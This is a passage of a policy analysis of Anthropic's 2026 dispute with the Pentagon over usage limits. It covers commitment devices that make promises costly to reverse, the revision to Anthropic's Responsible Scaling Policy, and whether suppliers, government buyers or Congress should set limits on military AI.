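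Independent members may not know enough to judge a deal. Mowshowitz describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its four members in October 2026 were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who advises the government on national security. Their combined experience is more useful for judging a military contract than for judging a model's hidden goals. Two of them understand how the Pentagon works, although people with careers in national security may also be more willing to trust it. A body with a budget can hire expertise. A well-known member can also help, since TNW (2026) reported that supporters think a name like Bernanke's makes the trust more embarrassing to ignore.

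Too much independence also causes problems. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it let the brand keep an independent board that Unilever couldn't easily remove. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion in pension money from Unilever. A critic told Fortune that the board could do whatever it liked, however much it damaged the parent company. Anthropic can reply that its trust only elects directors, who still have to consider stockholders' interests, and that the founders and employees can correct a serious mistake. However, those limits also make the trust easier to overrule when it is right.

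No board can veto a government order. Anthropic had to withdraw two models when the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026, and its trustees could not have blocked the supply chain risk designations. A board can decide only whether the company consents. Withholding consent still has some value because the government then has to use formal powers, which courts can review. Judge Lin struck down one designation, though the D.C. Circuit upheld the other. Lin's ruling came six months after Amodei's refusal, so a company without enough cash to wait that long may have to give in before a court can help.

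## How to make a public commitment costly to reverse

A board can refuse a large customer more easily if the company would lose a lot by giving in. Reversal cost is everything a company would lose by breaking or withdrawing a commitment. It is part of the cost of the concession in the bargaining test, and a developer can increase it before any customer makes a demand.

### Why a promise needs a penalty

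The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), explained how a negotiator can gain by giving up options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The seller has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that he won't pay more than $16,000. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000. The seller now has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

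The bet fails if the seller doesn't know about it. The seller could also pay the third party a small sum to cancel it, though bets with many people would be harder to cancel. And if the seller has made a similar bet never to accept less than $19,000, there will be no sale. Anthropic and the Pentagon reached that kind of stalemate in February 2026, when each had taken a position it could not abandon without embarrassment.

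Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to trade between companies. A company can reassure a partner by putting something valuable at risk, which economists call a hostage. For this to work, according to Raub (2009) in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, the hostage must be worth more to the company than what it would gain by breaking its word. The partner need not value the hostage. For example, an employee who buys a house near a new job reassures an employer who is paying for training, because leaving for a distant job would mean moving again.

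Some costs show that a promise is sincere without making it harder to break. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished sinking costs, which a leader incurs whatever happens next, from tying hands, which creates costs that a leader incurs only by backing down. If a developer sinks $50 million into safety research, the money is gone whether or not it later changes its rules, so the spending doesn't affect that decision. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but they also run a greater risk of war. A developer that ties its hands likewise runs a greater risk of losing the contract.

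A single action can be costly up front and also strengthen the incentive to follow through. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that a country that mobilises its army pays for it immediately and also improves its chances in a war. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added costs that a party pays up front but can later recover, and found in experiments that these made promises more credible even when the costs were low. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests using escrow this way to make a government's promises about AI believable. A developer could deposit money with an outside trustee and get it back after three years if it had kept its rule.

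### The sum a commitment has to beat

Suppose a developer has promised not to let anyone use its model to track people. A government agency offers it $100 million a year for three years to drop the rule. At a profit margin of 40%, the contract is worth $120 million. The developer also sees a 10% risk that refusing will cost it $2 billion of other revenue. At the same margin, that adds $80 million:

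> ($100m × 3 × 40%) + (10% × $2bn × 40%) = $120m + $80m = $200m

The commitment holds only if reversing it would cost more than $200 million.

The agency can increase the value of giving in by making a bigger threat. If it raises the risk of losing the developer's other revenue from 10% to 50%, giving in becomes worth $520 million. A penalty that would protect a developer from pressure by an ordinary customer may therefore fail against a government that can frighten the developer's other customers.

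Growth also weakens a fixed penalty. Patell and Guest warn that a cost that seems large when a country makes a promise may seem trivial once AI has made the country much richer. The same can happen to a company. A $200 million penalty would have equalled more than half of Anthropic's revenue in 2024, but little more than a day's revenue by the third quarter of 2026. A growing company should set its penalty as a share of revenue.

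### Nine devices, ranked

The table ranks nine devices by how well each would protect the promise in this example. The figures are invented and assume that a public reversal would annoy customers and cost the developer $40 million in profit.

| Device | Effect on the $200m sum | Who could enforce it | How to evade it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Contract terms others can enforce | Customers who have committed $750m may cancel: reversal costs up to $300m | Those customers, in court | Pay them to waive the right |
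| 2. Charter provision | A 75% chance that the required vote fails: trying to give in is worth $50m | Shareholders, or a trust with a vote | Reinterpret the provision, or win over the voters |
| 3. Outside audit | An 80% chance of exposing a secret breach that would lose $100m: reversal costs $80m | Customers who require a clean audit | Limit what the auditor sees |
| 4. Published exceptions | $40m from publicity and $30m from others demanding the same: reversal costs $70m | Customers, staff and the press | Call the exception something else, or claim secrecy |
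| 5. Cap on revenue from one customer | A cap of $50m a year halves the contract: giving in is worth $140m | The board, or lenders if a loan requires the cap | Sell through resellers or affiliates |
| 6. Limits trained into every edition | $35m to train a looser edition and $20m from a six-month delay: reversal costs $55m | Nobody, but the developer must do the work | Let the customer retrain the model |
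| 7. Dated policy with 90 days' notice of changes | $40m from publicity and $10m from the delay: reversal costs $50m | Possibly a consumer regulator | Grant a private exception |
| 8. Joint commitment by rivals | A 90% chance that the buyer stays, having no alternative: giving in is worth $92m | The rivals, if the pact is legal | Leave the pact |
| 9. Blog pledge | A 50% chance that anyone notices: reversal costs $20m | Nobody | Edit or delete the post |

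The ranking follows these sums except for joint commitments, which antitrust law makes too risky to rely on. Different figures could easily reorder the middle of the table, but the blog pledge would probably stay at the bottom.

Only the contract terms exceed $200 million on their own. They give customers a right to cancel, which is safer than a large fine because American courts often refuse to enforce a penalty far above the other side's likely loss. The threat depends on customers being willing to leave, and in this example those with more than two-thirds of the committed spending would have to cancel. A developer should therefore give the right to many customers who care about the rule, since the agency would find it hard to buy them all off.

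A charter provision doesn't bind shareholders who have enough votes to amend it alone. Anthropic's founders control most shareholder votes, so a provision would bind them only if amending it required someone else's consent.

Combining weaker devices helps, but less than adding up the figures suggests. The costs of overcoming published exceptions, an audit and trained limits add up to $205 million, which would be just enough to protect the promise. But that total counts some customers twice, because some who would leave over a published exception would also leave over a bad audit.

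An auditor checking a usage rule would need to see contracts and filter settings, including those for classified work. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its safety framework roughly once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. Its requirements for the outside experts who examine its risk assessments are a better model. These experts can't have a financial interest in the company, and they shouldn't belong to organisations that depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies.

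A promise about the limits trained into a model has to cover every edition of the model, because Anthropic and OpenAI already make less restrictive editions for approved customers. Patell and Guest also note that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests.

Capping the share of revenue that comes from any one customer keeps a developer from becoming dependent on that customer, but it doesn't stop the customer from threatening the developer's other revenue. A 10% cap would not have helped Anthropic against the Pentagon, whose contract was worth far less than 10% of Anthropic's revenue.

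### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise.

Anthropic also no longer commits unilaterally to meeting a security standard meant to stop foreign governments from stealing its models. It now recommends such measures for the whole industry. Williams and Freund found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. The company also added a public list of non-binding safety goals and a promise to publish risk reports every three to six months.

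Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and can't show that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It also promises to delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched.

#### The reasons given

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Its announcement added that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had described the highest of its own security standards as "currently not possible".

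Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the old policy had some bad effects on Anthropic's own safety work. He worried, for example, that the company had concentrated on a few measures to protect model weights and neglected ordinary security. Williams and Freund describe a related problem: Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

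#### What the reversal cost

The revision reduced trust in Anthropic, but there is no public sign that it cost the company much money. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter.

The loss of trust was greatest among people who follow AI safety closely. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes his account and a comment in which an Anthropic researcher told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, although he thought it better to admit this than to break them quietly later. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

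Anthropic had always kept the right to amend the policy. In an earlier version, the company said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. No customer could sue over the change, and the public had no right to advance notice.

This was a poor hostage by Raub's condition. Some of the loss fell on people outside the company who had supported or defended Anthropic because of the promise, and their disappointment did little to deter the change.

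#### Whether the Pentagon caused it

The new version took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, and some journalists connected the two. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* noted that Anthropic dropped its pledge the day news of Hegseth's threats broke. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), a CNN report carried by CP24, more cautiously described pressure from both the government and competitors.

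Only the timing links the revision to the Pentagon's request that Anthropic drop its usage limits, and there is better evidence against a connection. Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he began months before the request. He had an interest in defending the revision, but Anthropic released it with a detailed set of safety goals and its first risk report, which it could hardly have prepared in a day.

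The revision also didn't give the Pentagon what it asked for, because the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were outside the safety framework, and Anthropic kept them. SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* reports that Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told CNN the change reflected Anthropic's confidence in its product rather than military pressure.

Competition is a much better explanation, because Anthropic gave it as a reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A developer may therefore abandon a promise that is easy to reverse even if no customer asks it to.

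### What staff can add

Employees make a commitment more costly to reverse if they are hard to replace and willing to leave over a reversal. In the invented example, 50 resignations at $1 million each would add $50 million to the cost of reversing, the same amount the 90-day notice rule adds.

In February 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits and urging their own companies to refuse the same demands. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven when Google's staff protested against it, called the limits "reasonable" and said he had more sympathy for Anthropic's position than for Google's in 2018, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

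Both companies still signed agreements with the Pentagon. The letter may have encouraged OpenAI to seek limits on surveillance and weapons in its contract, but no public record shows that it did. Signing a letter does not by itself harm an employer, and OpenAI's staff had far more influence in November 2023, when they threatened to leave.

Staff can also reveal a breach that outsiders would miss. Under its safety framework, Anthropic lets employees report possible violations anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and gives the board quarterly updates. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. But the reporting process covers violations of the safety framework, so an employee who learned of a secret exception to the usage policy might have no formal way to report it. Extending the process to usage rules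 would take little effort and make secret exceptions riskier.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

If every leading developer refused the same use, a customer couldn't obtain it by switching between them. But US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a pact to refuse certain sales could look like an illegal boycott. Safety may not be a sufficient defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. A pact against the Pentagon's terms would be riskier still, because the federal government also enforces antitrust law.

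Even public statements can lead to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers may well lose, since executives can share an opinion without agreeing to act on it. But a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it not to discuss shared limits with competitors.

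Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which discussions regulators consider acceptable, but it would not necessarily stop private lawsuits.

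Companies can copy one another without making an agreement. After Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund. A developer could also promise to keep a limit for as long as its main competitors do. That is legally safer than a pact, but a customer could then persuade one competitor to drop the limit, and the others would no longer have to keep it. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

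### Commitments that leave room for correction

Karnofsky argues that a binding promise can force a company to keep doing the wrong thing. Anthropic's leaders thought the company's models might cross the next danger thresholds within about two years, and he saw no realistic way to build the required protections by then without a pause or something close to it. He thinks a rigid promise can also encourage staff to follow its letter and ignore its purpose. He would judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is bad.

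This is a strong objection to promises that depend on predicting technology. It applies less to a ban on mass surveillance, because a developer doesn't need to forecast the state of computer security to know whether it wants to help a government track its citizens. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons falls in between, because Amodei defended it partly by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough, and Claude's reliability could change.

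A developer can allow corrections and still make it hard to give in to a customer:

- **Tighten quickly, loosen slowly.** A stricter rule could apply at once, while a looser one would require 90 days' notice, a marked-up text and a published reason. The same delay should apply to private exceptions, with an agency's name withheld if necessary.
- **Keep new rules out of current deals.** If a looser rule couldn't apply to a contract already under negotiation, a customer would gain much less by demanding it.
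- **Set review dates.** A limit that depends on a model's reliability could come up for review every year, with test results published beforehand.
- **Make emergency changes temporary.** Independent directors could approve an urgent exception for 30 days, after which it would end unless the company completed the normal process.
- **Promise effort where results are uncertain.** Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or investment for safety goals. A company can keep that promise even if the research fails.

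Anthropic already does part of this. It issued three more versions of its framework between April and late May 2026 and published a marked-up copy of each, so readers could see what had changed. But they had no guaranteed time to object before a change took effect.

A notice period would also have helped in the Pentagon talks. If a 90-day rule had been in place that management couldn't waive, Amodei could truthfully have said he had no power to accept the Pentagon's terms by Hegseth's deadline. Schelling described the same advantage for a negotiator whose board can't meet in time to change his instructions. The Pentagon might have treated the delay as a refusal and carried out its threats, but if it still wanted Claude, it would have had a reason to extend the deadline.

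## Whether suppliers, government buyers or legislatures should set the limits

A commitment that is hard to reverse helps a developer keep its limits, but this is desirable only if the developer should be setting them. Pentagon officials say an elected government should decide how its forces use AI. Anthropic says a supplier may refuse uses it considers unsafe or wrong. Several analysts who criticised the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic think Congress should have the final say.

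### The government buyer's case

The argument has four steps:

1. Elected leaders answer to voters, courts and the legislature for how the state uses force.
2. A supplier's executives answer to none of them for military decisions.
3. A supplier that can refuse a lawful use takes part in those decisions anyway, and its refusal may leave soldiers without a tool during an operation.
4. The government should therefore be free to use what it buys for anything the law allows.

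Hegseth emphasised the third step when he said in a January 2026 speech, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*). The White House's June memorandum relies more on the first step and describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process.

Wei and Shu add that a supplier can shape military decisions without meaning to, because officers may gradually stop asking for things its model tends to refuse.

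Accountability is weakest where the work is secret and the executive interprets its own limits. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports the memorandum's emphasis on human responsibility but argues in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) that it works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances. Voters can't hold officials accountable for a surveillance programme they have never heard of. A Pentagon official could reply that secrecy is an even bigger problem for suppliers, because judges and congressional committees see some classified work, while Anthropic could see almost nothing of how the Pentagon used Claude.

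That reply supports the second step, but the fourth still doesn't follow. A commander who knows in advance that a model can't be used for autonomous weapons can plan around that limit, while an unexpected refusal is much more dangerous. The government's case is therefore strong against controls that a supplier can change or hide, but weaker against a written limit that the government was free to reject. It also doesn't justify punishing a company for declining to sell.

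### A military that can replace any model

Wei and Shu propose to solve the reliability problem through design. Their term "decision sovereignty" means that the state keeps control of six parts of a decision, even when it rents the model. The examples here are invented:

| What the state controls | Example: searching drone footage |
| --- | --- |
| Policy | Results may guide a patrol but not a strike |
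| Routing | One company's model searches first, and another's checks the result |
| Version | The unit keeps the version it tested until it approves an update |
| Constraints | The state decides which cases need a senior officer |
| Audit | A log records the model, the version and the rules that applied |
| Action | An officer approves whatever happens next |

If the first model refused a search, the state's own software would send the footage to another model or to human analysts. Wei and Shu would test each purchase by asking whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

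This would take a lot of preparation. The Pentagon was slow to replace Claude even though other suppliers were willing to help. Each substitute needs security approval and testing, and must be good enough for the job. The state's software also can't remove a refusal that a developer has trained into a model. It can only send the request to another model, which fails if every available model refuses.

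Wei and Shu's design doesn't let a model's output directly trigger the use of force. This restriction resembles Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, although Wei and Shu argue for state control. But the state would control the restriction and could remove it. The proposal gives the military a way to cope with a supplier's refusal but leaves open what limits the military itself should accept.

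### The supplier's case

Amodei gave several reasons for Anthropic's limits, and each can stand without the others.

One argument for letting suppliers set the limits is that a developer knows its model's faults. Military leaders also worry about such faults. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said people must be confident that AI will deliver violence only where they intend it, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*.

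A developer's knowledge of its model's faults is a better reason to make it warn buyers than to let it decide whether they can use the model. Suppose a developer finds that its model mistakes civilian lorries for military ones 2% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often human analysts make the same mistake, which the military probably knows better than the developer does. If analysts make it 5% of the time, refusing to supply the model could lead to more deaths.

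Another reason to let suppliers set limits is that companies are free to choose what business they take on. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider, and a supplier that makes such an offer restricts only the use of its own product.

The remaining reason is that the law lags behind what models make possible. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told Hendrix that monitoring a foreign target also captures messages from Americans, which a language model can analyse together with records bought from brokers. Toh thinks this conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, although he acknowledges that neither the Supreme Court nor Congress has directly addressed the question. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" may therefore not know which uses it has agreed to.

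Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, harshly criticised the Pentagon but wrote in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that Congress, not a company's terms of service, should set the legal boundaries for AI in war or surveillance. Nobody elected Amodei, and another executive might set limits for worse reasons. Duffy also told Hendrix that she didn't understand how Anthropic would detect mass surveillance. If most large data brokers built their products on Claude, for example, Anthropic might be supporting it indirectly.

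Anthropic could answer that when Congress has set no rule, overriding a supplier leaves the decision to the Pentagon alone. That is a good answer as long as the government can buy elsewhere. But if only one company had a model that could stop a major cyberattack, its refusal would be close to a veto, and the government would have a much stronger case for overriding it. A supplier's right to refuse is therefore easiest to defend when its refusal has the least effect. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wrote for the Council that the government depends on technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

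### The legislature's case

The argument for Congress starts from the weakness of contracts:

1. A contract binds only those who sign it.
2. When one supplier refuses a use, the government can look for another that will accept.
3. The executive can rewrite its own policies.
4. Only a law can therefore bind every supplier's government customers, and the next administration too.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists eight companies that agreed in May to supply classified networks "for lawful operational use". If each independently had an 80% chance of refusing a particular request, the chance that all eight would refuse would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the government would find a willing supplier about five times out of six. Real companies watch one another, which could make a unanimous refusal more or less likely. Refusals by seven would make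 the contract more valuable to the eighth, but might also embarrass it into refusing.

Rosen, who leads Oxford University's programme on cyber and technology policy, makes the third point about Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy, not a statute. She argues that contracts can't replace a proper legal framework. OpenAI negotiated its safeguards quickly and in private, without oversight from Congress. Neither its agreement nor Anthropic's prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners. Congress might not prohibit it either, since foreigners can't vote.

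A law would also make "any lawful use" terms safer. If Congress banned a use, every contract with those terms would stop permitting it, without anyone having to renegotiate. Suppliers could still set stricter limits.

The difficulty is getting Congress to write a clear law and the executive to follow it. Horowitz notes growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by Congress's rules. Until now Congress has mostly asked for information. For example, last year's defence act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it waives its review of an autonomous weapon (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

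A detailed law may also go out of date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that such a law could be written to expire after a year or two, which would make Congress revisit it. But if Congress then failed to agree on a replacement, the limit would disappear. It would be safer to require a review on that date and keep the old rule until Congress replaced it.

### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic:

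| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Guardrails Act, S. 4113 (17 March) | Slotkin (Democrat) | No AI for launching nuclear weapons, domestic mass surveillance, or killing without human involvement | Referred to committee |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (2 June) | Gillibrand (Democrat) | Similar bans, plus one on nuclear targeting; senior approval and notice to Congress for high-stakes uses | No co-sponsors at launch |
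| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, S. 4682 (4 June) | Kelly and Subramanyam (Democrats) | Human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons | Substantial parts added to the Senate's draft defence bill |
| HALO Act (by June) | Schiff (Democrat) | Accountable individuals for AI that recommends or attacks targets | Introduced |
| Coons–Reed bill (8 June) | Coons and Reed (Democrats) | A framework for autonomous weapons and military AI | Basis of the Senate's draft |
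| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (October) | Banks (Republican) and Gillibrand | Security reports from suppliers with AI contracts of $100 million or more | Introduced |

Few of these bills are likely to pass on their own, and any that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Their sponsors have a better chance if they add their proposals to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. Gillibrand's office said she planned to offer parts of her bill as amendments to it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

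The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Legis1. That version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, which would have to include a way to identify the commander responsible for each use of force.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is much more detailed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require that people be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record how it chose targets. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

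Even so, the Senate's rules on weapons are looser than Anthropic's. The committee would allow lethal autonomous weapons that meet its conditions, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09, although the new conditions make it less vague. The committee would also give more work to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

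The Senate draft would stop the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). However, the Arms Control Association found this protection less specific than those in the other Democratic bills. Responsible Statecraft reports that Slotkin's bill bans spying on people in the United States "without a legal reason". An agency could argue that it has a legal reason to analyse records it bought lawfully, so Congress would need to mention purchased data explicitly to rule out that argument.

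The two versions could conflict with the President's June order to update Directive 3000.09. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly's provision would write the 2023 directive into law, effectively overriding any update that removed people from decisions to kill. Kelly still voted against the defence bill because of its cost and the administration's conduct in the war with Iran. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9.

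None of this was law by late October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft on 15 October. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published a week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include AI limits in the final version. The closer House vote and the differences between the texts make it hard to predict which limits will survive.

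### Europe and China

The European Union's general law on AI doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European developer that refused a military use would therefore have to rely on its contract, as Constantin notes, with no regulator to appeal to. The law does set limits for civilian customers, such as a ban on building face recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. A police force can't get around that ban by changing suppliers, which is the advantage that supporters of legislation see in a general rule. But European governments kept their armed forces outside the law, so it offers no model for settling a dispute like Anthropic's.

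China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to make civilian companies' technology available to the armed forces. Rosen reports that commentators linked to the Chinese state, who have an obvious interest in saying so, presented the Anthropic dispute as proof that this policy gives China an advantage. China's armed forces may well face fewer public refusals, but a company that can't safely refuse may also be reluctant to report that its model is unreliable.

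Limits set in Washington also affect other countries. Rosen warns that NATO allies using Claude in shared systems could face legal uncertainty and the cost of removing it. Wei and Shu suggest that allies agree on common rules for approval, logging and human control, and let each country choose its own models. This would make an alliance less dependent on any one supplier's policy, or on one government's dispute with that supplier.

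### Purchasing reforms

Congress and the Pentagon could also change how the government buys AI, without settling which uses are acceptable.

The easiest reform is to publish the contract terms that govern use. Duffy complained in February that people were debating a contract nobody outside had seen. An agency could publish the permitted purposes, the prohibited uses, who controls the filters and what happens after a breach, while keeping operational details secret. This would make it harder for a company to describe a weak limit as a strong one. But even these terms could show an enemy what a military system won't do, so some would belong in a classified annex that congressional committees could read.

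Under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, suppliers would report thefts of model weights within 72 hours and worrying model behaviour within seven days, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate. This would help the Pentagon judge whether a model is safe to rely on, which suppliers often know before it does. But the reports would go to the Pentagon, so the public would learn little about what the Pentagon may do with the models.

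The government could also line up several suppliers for each task. The June memorandum ordered agencies to speed up adoption of models from multiple vendors, and Basumallik and colleagues report that the House and Senate drafts include provisions on competition in AI procurement. If the Pentagon had taken this approach with Anthropic, it could have kept Claude for most work and sent the two disputed kinds of task to another supplier. Officers would reasonably object to having to remember in an emergency which model may do what, but routing software like Wei and Shu's could send each task to a permitted model.

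Officials would then have less reason to punish a supplier for refusing, but the refusal would also be less likely to stop the work, as with the Pentagon's cloud contracts. This could protect suppliers, so it is worth supporting for that purpose, but someone who wants to stop mass surveillance should still push for a law.

Banning the government from using exclusion powers to win contract disputes would reduce its leverage more than any other reform. Duffy asked Congress to clarify that powers meant for foreign adversaries can't be used for political retribution against American companies. The stand-alone bills concentrate on how the Pentagon uses AI and how suppliers secure it, and don't settle this question. Section 812 of the Senate's defence bill, on information relating to supply chain risk, is worth checking.

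Such a ban would have mattered far more to Anthropic than the contract, because the designation threatened its sales to other customers. Even with a ban, the Pentagon could have ended the contract or held a new competition, options Rosen says it should have considered.

The ban would need careful wording, because the D.C. Circuit had a fair point that a model trained to refuse certain tasks can cause problems whatever the developer's motives. An agency should be able to keep such a model out of its own systems, including those its contractors build. Congress could allow such exclusions and forbid penalties that affect a supplier's unrelated business.

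Officials might also disguise a punishment as a security finding. Judge Lin could identify retaliation partly because Hegseth and Michael had put their anger in writing, and more cautious officials would leave less evidence. Congress could make the ban harder to evade by requiring an agency to show what risk would remain after it ended the contract, as assessed by someone who took no part in the negotiations. In an emergency, the agency could exclude the product for 30 days while that person assessed the risk.
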